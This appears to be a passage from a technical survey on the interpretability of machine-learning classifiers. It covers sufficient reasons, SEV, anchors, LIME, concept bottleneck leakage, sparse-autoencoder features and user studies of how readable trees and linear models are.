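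A decision can have an SEV of 1 and still depend on many features. The parity of ten features is an example. A case and its reference have opposite parities, so they differ on at least one feature, and copying that feature from one to the other flips the decision. Both SEVs are therefore 1 for every case, even though the only sufficient reason for any decision contains all ten features. A low SEV⁻ means only that there is a short way to flip the decision, which is useful to a refused applicant.

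### Choosing the reference

Changing the reference can change the SEV even if the classifier and the case stay the same. Suppose the bank refuses someone with a job, a poor record, no guarantor and no collateral. In a district where most borrowers qualify through a job and a clean record, a typical approved applicant has only those two features, and SEV⁻ is 1 because only the record must change. In a university town where most borrowers are students whose parents guarantee the loan and provide collateral, a typical approved applicant has only a guarantor and collateral, and SEV⁻ is 2 because both of those features must change.

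A reference can also be too far from the case to be useful. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, give the example of a 21-year-old who is told that 15 years of credit history instead of three would have secured a loan. The explanation changes one feature and is correct about the model, but it describes someone who started borrowing at the age of six. They want a reference that is close to the case, requires few changes and results in a description of a realistic person. These aims conflict because a distant reference tends to give a lower SEV⁻.

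One of their solutions groups the cases with the opposite decision into clusters and uses the centre of the nearest cluster, so an expert can check the short list of references in advance. Another moves the reference slightly, to a point where the model is more confident of the opposite decision. A third, for decision trees, treats every leaf with the opposite label as a possible reference. For one applicant in the FICO data, the average reference and the nearest cluster centre each required three changes, the adjusted reference two and the tree-based method one. The last method works only for trees, so some of this difference may come from the classifier.

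The tree-based version is often 1 because, when a test leads directly to two leaves with different labels, changing the tested feature is enough to move a case from one leaf to the other. By searching the Rashomon set, the follow-up found trees with an average of exactly 1 and no loss of accuracy. But the other trees of similar accuracy in the comparison also had low averages, so this measure hardly distinguishes between the trees.

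If any case with the opposite decision can serve as the reference, the resulting advice can be absurd. In the first of the two SEV papers, a program called DiCE produced this explanation for a prediction of reoffending: the person would have counted as low risk with five juvenile crimes instead of one. The explanation from SEV⁻ was one prior crime instead of two.

Banks and courts may also want explanations to exclude changes that nobody can make. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex from the explanations of a linear model of reoffending, 34% of the cases had no explanation left, because even changing all the other features did not flip the prediction. Retraining reduced this share to 3% but also lowered the model's accuracy from 68% to 65%. They warn that such exclusions can hide bias, since a model can still use age when its explanations leave it out.

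### Reasons that hold with high probability

Allowing a reason to fail occasionally can make it much shorter. Suppose a classifier outputs yes if feature A holds, except when exactly nine of ten other features hold. For someone with all eleven features, the only sufficient reason consists of all eleven, because losing any one of them changes the answer. But if the ten other features are independent and each holds half the time, exactly nine of them hold in about 1% of cases, so feature A alone is a reason with an error of about 1%. Blanc and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct such gaps between one feature and all of them.

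The error depends on the assumed distribution, even when the classifier and the person stay the same. If each of the ten features instead holds for 90% of people, exactly nine hold in 39% of cases, and A alone is a poor reason.

A very common decision causes the opposite problem. If 90% of the bank's applicants have a job and a clean record, and guarantors and collateral are as common as before, the bank approves 92.5% of applicants. A reason that only has to make approval 90% likely can then be empty, because approval is already that likely with no features fixed. A reason should therefore raise the probability well above the overall rate.

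Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, made this kind of reason practical for classifiers of any type. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case satisfies, and its precision is

P[f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the conditions],

where x is the case, f the classifier and z a random variation of x. They require a precision of at least 95%. Among the rules that meet this requirement, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that a random variation satisfies its conditions.

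For tables, the program keeps the values in the anchor and takes the rest of the row from another record. This preserves the relationships among the replaced features, but not their relationships with the fixed ones. For text, it replaces words with similar words of the same grammatical type. For pictures, it keeps some regions and pastes them over another image, so parts of a beagle may appear under water. The paper acknowledges that such pictures are quite unrealistic, so high precision on them is little evidence of high precision on ordinary photographs.

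For a model of Lending Club loans, a credit score of at most 649 was enough to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, an anchor for a good loan also needed a condition on the loan amount. Cases near the decision boundary may need longer anchors, so anchors will tend to be longer in a population with many borderline applicants.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines precision using the data distribution instead of artificial variations. It then averages precision over the population to get one number for how well a method explains a classifier. This number can differ greatly from the average a program computes on variations it generates itself.

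The Anchors program does not guarantee short reasons. It starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves precision. Blanc and colleagues note that for some classifiers with an average reason size of 2, this method returns nearly the longest reasons possible. Like greedy tree learners, it can miss features that are useful only together. For example, the label might be yes when exactly one of A and B holds, with 18 irrelevant features and all inputs equally likely. The program then adds conditions at random until it picks A or B, and returns eight conditions on average, although two would be enough. The full version keeps several candidate rules at each step, which makes such long reasons less likely but does not rule them out.

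Blanc and colleagues' method follows one path through a surrogate tree without building the rest, and at each step tests the feature that makes the output most stable under random changes to the input. For most inputs, the features on this path are guaranteed to be a reason with small error, and their number is at most polynomial in the classifier's average reason size. The guarantee again assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

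Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) extend these reasons to linear explanations. In their example, a customer gets an interest rate of 8%. The explanation attributes 11 percentage points to a short credit history and −3 to low debt, for a total of 8. They allow at most k nonzero weights and require the explanation to reproduce the model's output for the case being explained. The relevance error measures how much the model's output varies among inputs to which the explanation gives the same total.

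Because this error is hard to minimise, their programs minimise the average squared difference between the explanation and the model over random variations of the case. The probability of a variation falls by a factor of e^σ for each feature that differs from the case. With σ = 0, all variations are equally likely, and a larger σ keeps them closer to the case. The relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the average squared error. A random variation agrees with the case on the k chosen features with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k, and the average over only the variations that agree is at most the overall average divided by that probability.

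With five weights, the factor is 32 for σ = 0 and about 1.3 for σ = 3. But at σ = 3, a variation of a case with 20 features differs from the case on fewer than one feature on average, so the better guarantee covers little more than the case and its nearest neighbours. The user chooses σ. Because the variations change each feature independently, they can include people who could not exist.

### Simple models fitted around one input

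LIME, an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to a complicated one around a single input. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) describes LIME as sampling many points near the input, labeling them with the complicated model and fitting a simple function to the results. This function, often a linear one with few weights, is the explanation.

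The size of the neighbourhood can change even the sign of a weight. Suppose the model is f(x) = x³ − 3x and the case is x = 0. If the sampled points are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation s, the best-fitting line has a slope of 3s² − 3. For s = 0.5 the slope is −2.25, so the feature seems to lower the output, while for s = 2 the slope is +9, so it seems to raise it. Each line is the best fit for its neighbourhood, so a user who does not know s cannot tell what the weight means.

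Users can also apply an explanation too widely. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a program predicts the sentiment of film reviews, and the word "not" has a positive weight in the explanation for "This movie is not bad". A reader might wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in "not good". An anchor with the conditions "not" and "bad" makes clear that it applies only to reviews containing both words.

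An explanation also needs enough samples. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, study methods that replace some features with reference values, such as zero or the mean, and observe the model's output. Identifying which 3 of 20 features matter takes about 10 bits of information, because there are 1,140 possibilities. Identifying 10 of 200 takes about 54 bits. Each query supplies limited information, so with too few queries no method can reliably find the right features. They also found a range of sample sizes where the best possible method would succeed but the regressions used in practice still fail. These limits help explain why two runs of LIME on the same case can disagree, and why dividing a picture into finer regions can make the explanation worse.

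Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, link local explanations to a model's accuracy on new data. The usual measure of their quality, neighbourhood fidelity, takes a case x from the population and averages the squared difference between the model and x's explanation at points x′ near x. It is an error, so lower is better. Li and colleagues reverse the roles of the points. They take x from the population, choose a nearby x′, and check how well the explanation for x′ predicts the model's output at x:

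E[(f(x) − g_x′(x))²],

where g_x′ is the explanation for x′. The test point is then always a realistic case, whereas the usual measure can be dominated by artificial points that never occur.

Their main theorem bounds a model's average squared error on new cases by a sum of three parts, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- its squared error on the training cases;
- the reversed fidelity error, on both training and new cases;
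- the complexity of the simple explanations, multiplied by a factor ρ.

If there are m training cases, ρ lies between 1 and √m. It is 1 if all the neighbourhoods are the same and √m if none of them overlap. In a simple setting where each neighbourhood covers 1% of the population, ρ is 10. The complexity term usually shrinks as 1/√m, so a factor of 10 is equivalent to having a hundredth as many cases. This makes sense, because each explanation has to rely on the 1% of cases in its neighbourhood.

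The bound is useful only if neighbourhoods can be wide enough to overlap without making the explanations inaccurate. The guarantee is therefore better for a model that a few broad linear pieces approximate well than for a model that needs a separate one for nearly every case. In experiments with neural networks on several public datasets, ρ grew roughly as m^0.2 when the widths were suitable. With 10,000 cases, ρ would be about 6, compared with a maximum of 100. For high-dimensional data such as images, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, and the bound becomes trivial.

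A second theorem covers explanations that can overfit. LIME can draw as many new points as it needs, but programs such as MAPLE reuse one finite sample of real cases and give more weight to those near the input. With a narrow neighbourhood, an explanation may depend on only a few cases and fail on others nearby. The theorem bounds the error on new cases by the error on the sample plus the same complexity term. The experiments mostly confirmed that wider neighbourhoods reduce the gap between the two errors. The theorem requires the model and the neighbourhoods to come from separate data, and it bounds only the average error over all inputs, so the explanation for a particular person may still be poor.

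### Limiting average reason size in advance

Dziugaite and colleagues leave judgements about individual predictions out of their framework, but it can include a limit on an average over predictions. For example, let H_I contain every classifier in H whose average reason size under the data distribution is at most 3. This set does not depend on the training sample, so the usual theorems apply. The same is true of limits on average path length, average neighbourhood fidelity, or average SEV with a reference chosen in advance.

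Replacing the unknown average with the average over the training sample makes the set of permitted classifiers depend on the sample. Suppose each applicant's record contains a unique customer number and twenty yes-or-no features. A classifier looks up the number in a list of the training cases and outputs the recorded label if it finds the number. Otherwise, it outputs the parity of the twenty features.

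This classifier makes no training errors, and the customer number alone is a sufficient reason for every training case, so its average reason size on the sample is 1. A new applicant's number is not on the list, so the reason for that decision must include the number and all twenty features. If parity is unrelated to repayment, the prediction is no better than chance.

A limit of 3 on the true average excludes this classifier, but the same limit on the training average admits it, along with a similar classifier for every other labelling of the sample. The learner can then always reach zero training error, so reaching it is no evidence that the risk is low. A bound that covers the whole of H remains valid, because it applies to any classifier the learner might choose, but the tighter bound that a smaller class would have allowed no longer holds.

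*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) discusses the obvious fix of applying the standard bound to the union of all the sets that any sample could have produced. This union can be so rich that the bound is useless. Here it contains a lookup classifier for every possible list of customers.

Held-out data are a simpler remedy. If the bank measures reason sizes on separate cases, the resulting set of classifiers does not depend on the training sample, so the accuracy bounds for that set hold. The separate cases don't need labels. However, a classifier could still have short reasons only on those cases, so the bank should measure the chosen classifier again on fresh ones. With reasons of at most 20 features and 1,000 fresh cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured average within 0.9 features of the true one with 95% confidence. If the bank uses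 the same cases to compare a thousand classifiers, the margin grows to 1.5 features. Sun and colleagues checked their models in this way, training them to have low SEVs on the training cases but reporting the averages on test cases.

The other remedy is to make sure that the set of permitted classifiers hardly changes when one training case does. Foster and colleagues call a family of sets β-stable if, whenever two samples differ in one case, every classifier in one set has a counterpart in the other whose loss is within β on every possible input. One of their bounds adds to the training loss a measure of the sets' complexity and

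(1 + 2βm) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 1,000 cases, 95% confidence and a maximum loss of 1, this last term is about 0.04 if β = 0 and 0.12 if β = 1/1,000. At β = 0.1 it is far above 1, so the bound is useless.

The lookup classifiers are as unstable as possible. If a new customer replaces one in the sample, no classifier in the new set matches the old one on every input, so β is 1. More generally, if each prediction counts as either right or wrong, two losses are either equal or differ by 1, so β can be below 1 only if the two sets contain the same functions. Stability is therefore more promising for models that output a probability and are scored with a loss that changes gradually. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest studying how to modify explanation methods to make them stable.

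### Shifting populations and people with long reasons

If the data shifts, an unchanged classifier can violate a limit on average reason size that it satisfied when the bank adopted it a year earlier. This could happen with the linear rule if the first feature became rare. A shift in the data can also lower an anchor's precision, and an SEV reference may no longer be typical.

The bank can monitor reason sizes as soon as applications arrive, because it only needs to run its own classifier, but it may wait years to learn whether the loans are repaid. A rise in average reason size could therefore be an early sign that the applicants have changed, although accuracy can also fall while reasons stay short.

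Even in a stable population, an average can hide people whose decisions are very hard to explain. If 98% of applicants can be given a one-feature reason and 2% need 40 features, the average is 1.78. The classifier meets an average limit of 2, yet the bank cannot give a short reason to 200 of every 10,000 applicants. Some measures leave such people out of the average. When explanations of the reoffending model could not use age or sex, a third of the cases had no SEV and were left out.

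Cooper and colleagues avoid this by requiring a short reason for every possible input, which also makes the distribution irrelevant. But this can rule out a classifier because of a combination of features that may never occur. A compromise is to limit the share of people whose reasons exceed, say, five features. Whether a classifier meets that limit depends only on the classifier and the data distribution, so the limit still defines a legitimate H_I. To protect the members of a small group, the bank would have to apply the limit within that group, as with fidelity.

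## What the inputs mean

Limits on depth, on nonzero weights and on the length of reasons restrict the number of features but not what a feature may be. A tree of depth 3 might test an applicant's age, income and debt, or it might test the 17th, 402nd and 1,881st coordinates of a neural network's internal state, the list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Anyone can follow either tree by hand, and each decision depends on at most three features. But an applicant who is refused and told that coordinate 402 was above 0.31 still doesn't know why. In Lipton's terms, the second tree is simulatable but not decomposable.

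### Any classifier as a single test

If the output of a yes-or-no classifier h is one of the features, a tree that tests only that feature has depth 1, so a limit on depth allows h however complicated it is. The other limits on form allow it too, because h is then also a linear classifier with one nonzero weight, and each of its decisions has a sufficient reason of one feature.

An interpretable class therefore needs an approved list of features φ₁, …, φₚ as well as a limit on form. Its members are the classifiers

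t(φ₁(x), …, φₚ(x)),

where t is a small tree or a sparse linear classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues' anchor for bad loans is a practical example close to the depth-1 case. Its only condition is a credit score of at most 649, but a credit score is itself the output of a statistical model. Whether the rule is interpretable depends on whether the reader accepts that score as a feature.

The list of features must also be fixed before anyone draws the training sample. The guarantee of 12 percentage points for depth-3 trees, with 20 features and 1,000 examples, depends on this. If a network learns the features from the same 1,000 examples, the count of trees must include those built on every list the network could have produced, and the guarantee may become useless.

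The columns in a table of loan applications are usually features that a person can understand. Photographs and documents have no such columns, so someone has to construct the features.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two parts. A network g gives the input a score for each of several named concepts, such as "bone spurs", and a second classifier f predicts the label from those scores alone. The training examples need concept labels as well as the final label. There are three ways to train the parts:

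- independently, where f learns from the true concept values;
- sequentially, where g learns first and f then learns from g's scores;
- jointly, where both parts minimise the loss on the label plus λ times the loss on the concepts.

On 36,369 knee X-rays with ten medical concepts, the jointly trained model predicted the severity of arthritis with a typical error of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, the jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of birds, the independently trained model 24.0% and the ordinary network 17.5%. Using named concepts raised the error rate on birds by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points but did not raise the error on X-rays.

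The second step, f, was a linear classifier for birds but a small neural network for X-rays, so for X-rays f was not readable even though its inputs were.

Koh and colleagues used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network could recognise the species and then report the wing colour assigned to it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the score for "wing pattern" seemed to depend on the whole bird, though they warn that their methods for locating the relevant pixels may be unsuitable for these models.

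### Leakage

Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so they can carry information that their names do not convey, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives "bone spur" a score of 0.91 for patients with a spur and mild arthritis, and 0.95 for those with a spur and severe arthritis. Both scores correctly round to "yes", but a tree with a single test at 0.93 can use them to separate mild from severe arthritis.

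Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether a model's concept scores carry extra information by training X-ray models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which predicted the grade from their own score for the concept, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. A score that carried only information about the concept could not have done so much better than the true value. Independently trained models did about as well as the true values.

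However, keeping the label out of g's training does not prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then used the two scores to predict whether the digit was even. Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so a predictor given their true values could do no better than chance. The second network was right 69% of the time, because the scores reflect how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, and this depends on which digit it shows.

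In another experiment, the label was yes if at least two of three independent concepts held, but the model had scores for only two of them. If those two agree, they determine the label. Otherwise, it depends on the third. A model given only the true values of two concepts can therefore be at most 75% accurate. Jointly trained models exceeded 90%, so their two scores must have carried information about the third concept.

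Using yes-or-no values instead of scores helps only partly. Mahinpei and colleagues also predicted whether a digit was even from meaningless concepts, each defined by which side of a random plane the image's pixel values fall on.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Restricting the number of features can help limit how much hidden information they carry. A classifier with k yes-or-no inputs can distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of input, so a few of them cannot carry much, but this bound does not apply if even one input is an unrounded score.

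*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes information-theoretic measures of leakage, including one based on how much more information a concept's score carries about the label than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs and got 0.052 for the standard bottleneck and 0.002 for the best design. But the best design predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so its concept scores do not explain its decisions even though they have little leakage.

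*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a training penalty that pushes each score to keep only information about its own concept. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different penalty, which reduced leakage about the label by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145.

### Incomplete concept lists

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of birds. A model whose linear classifier also received 500 unnamed inputs identified 73.3%. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights, about as many as two leak-free models trained from different random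 starts. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable.

The overlap suggests that the named concepts kept their meaning. But for at least a quarter of all the birds, the leaky model was right and the other was wrong, and the 22 named concepts are unlikely to explain those answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a leak-free model with the same list explains no more and is much less accurate. That is a good reason to deploy the leaky model, but not to include it in the interpretable class, since 500 of its 522 inputs are not on the approved list.

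Named concepts also let users correct mistakes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set its score to zero and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy substantially, but leakage can cause corrections to make predictions worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studied bird models with 50 concepts and additional unnamed inputs, trained to perform well once a user had corrected every concept. The concepts were corrected one at a time in random orders, and in 91.2% of these orders the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Penalising such increases during training lowered this share to 51.4% and made the remaining increases very small, with almost no change in accuracy. A likely cause is that f learns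 to rely on particular combinations of scores and unnamed inputs, including g's usual mistakes, and a correction creates a combination that was absent from training.

### Sparse layers on network features

People can also let a network learn its own features and interpret them afterwards. Many image classifiers end in a linear layer that computes each class's score from a few thousand features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced this layer with a sparse one, using a mixture of L1 and squared penalties. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features per class reduced accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%. Each class used few features, but the whole layer still had at least 20,000 nonzero weights.

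To show what a feature responds to, the researchers used image regions that activate it strongly and artificial images designed to activate it. They then showed people five features for an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs the model would rate most likely to belong to that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

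The method also exposed a fault in a toxic-comment classifier that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of religious and other groups as toxic. In the sparse version, many features that lowered the toxicity score responded to such words. When Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the threshold.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

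A single coordinate of a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the network's internal state h as a much longer list of features z, of which only a few are active at once. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the reconstruction of h from z. The L1 penalty here limits the activity of the features and not the weights of a classifier. A language model then usually names each feature by looking at texts that activate it.

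Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether these features make better classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran the texts through Google's language model Gemma 2. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two labels and fitted a linear classifier with an L1 penalty. They compared it with five standard methods trained directly on Gemma 2's internal state. When they chose the method for each task by its performance on validation data, they chose a sparse autoencoder for 14 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than when they chose from the standard methods alone. The features also gave no average advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy.

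A readable classifier can be worth using even if it isn't the most accurate. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that in one setting, with a smaller Gemma model, classifiers with a single feature averaged 76.5% accuracy on the 113 tasks and those with five features averaged 81.0%. But the features are imperfect. On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where the true features are known, the best autoencoder recovered them with an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true feature labels reached 0.974. Newer designs have improved results on the 113 tasks only slightly. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports beating earlier autoencoders on another benchmark but only marginal gains on this one.

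A feature's name can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian items almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, for mentions of living rooms, ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99% of the time in English but only 64% of the time after translation into French. It did not activate on the French phrase at all, so an accurate name would have specified mentions in English.

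Retraining an autoencoder can change the features it produces, so anyone who approves a list of features needs to keep the autoencoder that produced it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies how features differ between training runs with different random seeds. Given only the written descriptions of 100 features, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

### Features written by language models

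A language model can also write the features and then judge whether each one applies. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write ten yes-or-no features for each task and judge whether each applied to every example. A linear classifier learned the weights. They then gave the language model the classifier's errors and a record of which features had helped, and it proposed replacements, for up to 15 rounds. One feature for sorting news was whether the text contains "sports-specific terminology".

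| Task | Linear classifier on word frequencies | Ten written features | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion (7 classes) | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Each test set had only about 100 cases, so the small differences mean little, even averaged over three splits. The gap on credit risk is large. When the language model classified applicants directly, it labeled 77% to 85% of them risky and did no better than chance. The written features for this task included thresholds that an ordinary tree could also test, such as having at least one account insolvent for over 60 days.

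The model revises the features after seeing training errors, so the list of features depends on the training sample. The test results remain valid, but a bound that assumes a fixed list of ten features does not apply.

### Has the complexity only moved?

A critic can object that a large network still does most of the computation in all of these systems, and that the small classifier at the end is readable only because the difficult part is computing its inputs. The depth-1 argument shows that this can be true in the extreme case. The usual reply is that people can check named features one at a time. A radiologist can look at an X-ray and say whether the network is wrong about a bone spur, which isn't possible for a coordinate of a network because it has no correct value.

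Such checks are feasible for short lists. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,200 labelled cases are enough to measure the accuracy of ten features to within 5 percentage points each, with 95% confidence for all ten together. That requires about 12,000 judgements. The same guarantee for 112 bird concepts requires about 1,700 cases and 190,000 judgements.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that makes informal checks easier. It shows texts that activate a feature, lets users try their own text, and tabulates the classifier's errors when the feature is active. Inspecting single features can also reveal problems in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that separated human from machine-written text fairly well and found that it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, machine-written texts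 were more likely to end with a full stop. They could reach the same conclusion by examining an ordinary classifier, without a sparse autoencoder.

Accuracy checks do not rule out leakage, as the bone-spur scores of 0.91 and 0.95 show. Even yes-or-no features can leak information through their errors. Suppose a network reports whether an applicant is an adult and, separately, whether the applicant is a child. It is always right, except that it answers yes to both for a minority that makes up 2% of applicants. Each feature is at least 98% accurate, but a tree of depth 2 can use them to refuse exactly that minority. Checking the features separately would probably not reveal the problem. Someone reading the tree would notice a leaf for people who are both adults and children, but could miss a combination that is less obviously impossible.

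The reply is therefore strongest where someone can determine a feature's value without the network. Anyone can look up whether an account has been insolvent for over 60 days, so hardly any complexity has moved into that feature. If an applicant contests a decision based on less obvious features, a person can fill in the values by hand and rerun the small classifier. If the decision stays the same, it no longer depends on the network. If it changes, the network either misjudged a feature or passed on information that the feature's name does not convey.

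## Dependence on who is reading the model

The number of tests, weights or features in a model is the same for every reader, but people differ in what they can do with the model. Researchers measure what people can do by giving them a model and asking questions about it that have correct answers.

### Working out a prediction by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, participants worked out the answer for one input and then said what the answer would be after a change to one feature. The tree was a flowchart, and the other two models came as arithmetic worksheets. The features were numbers without any meaning, so nobody could rely on background knowledge. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple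 check and said they had tried:

| Model | First answer right | "What if" answer right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone who guessed would be right half the time on each question, so the "what if" result for the network is no better than chance. Some participants also spent more than 30 minutes on the network. Participants did best with trees on both tasks, but more than a third still got at least one of the two answers wrong.

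The worksheet may partly explain the gap between trees and logistic regression. People had to multiply inputs by weights such as −0.26, add up the results, calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if this was at least 0.5. The formula was unnecessary, because its result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least zero. A scoring card with whole-number points avoids both the decimal weights and the formula, but the experiment did not include one.

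Slack and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of operations a computer performs for a given input, because this measure applies to any kind of model. In a tree, each test uses three operations and the leaf uses two, so the count depends only on path length. In one tree, an input that reached a leaf after five tests took 17 operations, and one that reached a leaf after ten took 32. As the count rose, people took longer over the trees and made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because their counts varied less.

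The number of operations needed to use a decision tree depends on the input, so the same tree can be easy to use for one person's case and hard for another's. A depth limit caps only the number needed for the hardest case.

### Seeing how a model works and catching its mistakes

Being able to predict a model's output does not necessarily help people use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments where 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same predictions for typical apartments.

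People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed their model no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. On typical apartments, both groups would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so both predicted far too high a price. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

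The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants had to make their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected the mistake better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. A hospital that gives doctors a scoring card might therefore also need to warn them about unusual patients.

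In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating typical prices. Limiting the number of nonzero weights therefore helps people understand a model, but people who can simulate a model may still miss its errors.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied sets of if-then rules that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, again so that nobody could use prior knowledge. They varied the rules and measured how long people took to answer correctly:

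- each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, added about 6 seconds;
- each extra term in a rule's output added about 2 seconds;
- each extra line added about 1 second;
- repeating the same conditions in more rules had no significant effect.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because participants had instructions to put accuracy before speed. People took longer on "what if" questions than on simulation and made more errors. Slack and colleagues found that people answered "what if" questions faster, but their participants had just worked through the original input.

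Making a model shorter by making its parts richer may not make it easier to read, because readers may have to learn new concepts. On one dataset, *Literati* (2026), a method for learning trees whose nodes use curves, matched the training accuracy of an ordinary 40-leaf tree with only 20 leaves. But a reader has to understand each curve, and only a test with people could show whether this takes less time than reading the extra leaves.

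The most detailed evidence on ordinary trees comes from *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), who asked up to 69 people 98 questions about trees that classify animals. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question had the strongest influence on how long people took to answer and how difficult they found it. In the simplest task, classifying an animal, greater depth significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons.

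When people rated the difficulty of whole trees, the number of leaves correlated most strongly with the average rating, at 0.97, compared with 0.57 for depth. These figures come from only 11 trees with at most 11 leaves each, so they may not hold for larger trees.

Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Interpretability for Different Types of Machine Learning Models*, fitted a regression to users' answers about models. According to Babbar and colleagues, the results favoured deep trees over shallow ones with the same number of leaves. This may be because a deep tree can handle common cases quickly. For example, the tree of depth 10 for "all ten of these features" needs just under two tests on average when all inputs are equally likely.

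Piltaver and colleagues found no such preference when they compared two trees with nine leaves, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4. Only 29% of people saw more than a slight difference, and they were about evenly split over which tree was better. Both studies nevertheless suggest that a depth limit alone is a poor guide to how readable people will find a tree.

Some recent work still relies on counts. *ConceptTree* (2026), which learns trees to explain robots' decisions, compares the number of concepts a tree uses for one decision with the number of nonzero weights in a linear classifier. This is a reasonable way to compare the work needed for one prediction, because the linear classifier's total can depend on every nonzero weight, but it does not measure how much someone must read to understand each model as a whole.

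### Differences between readers

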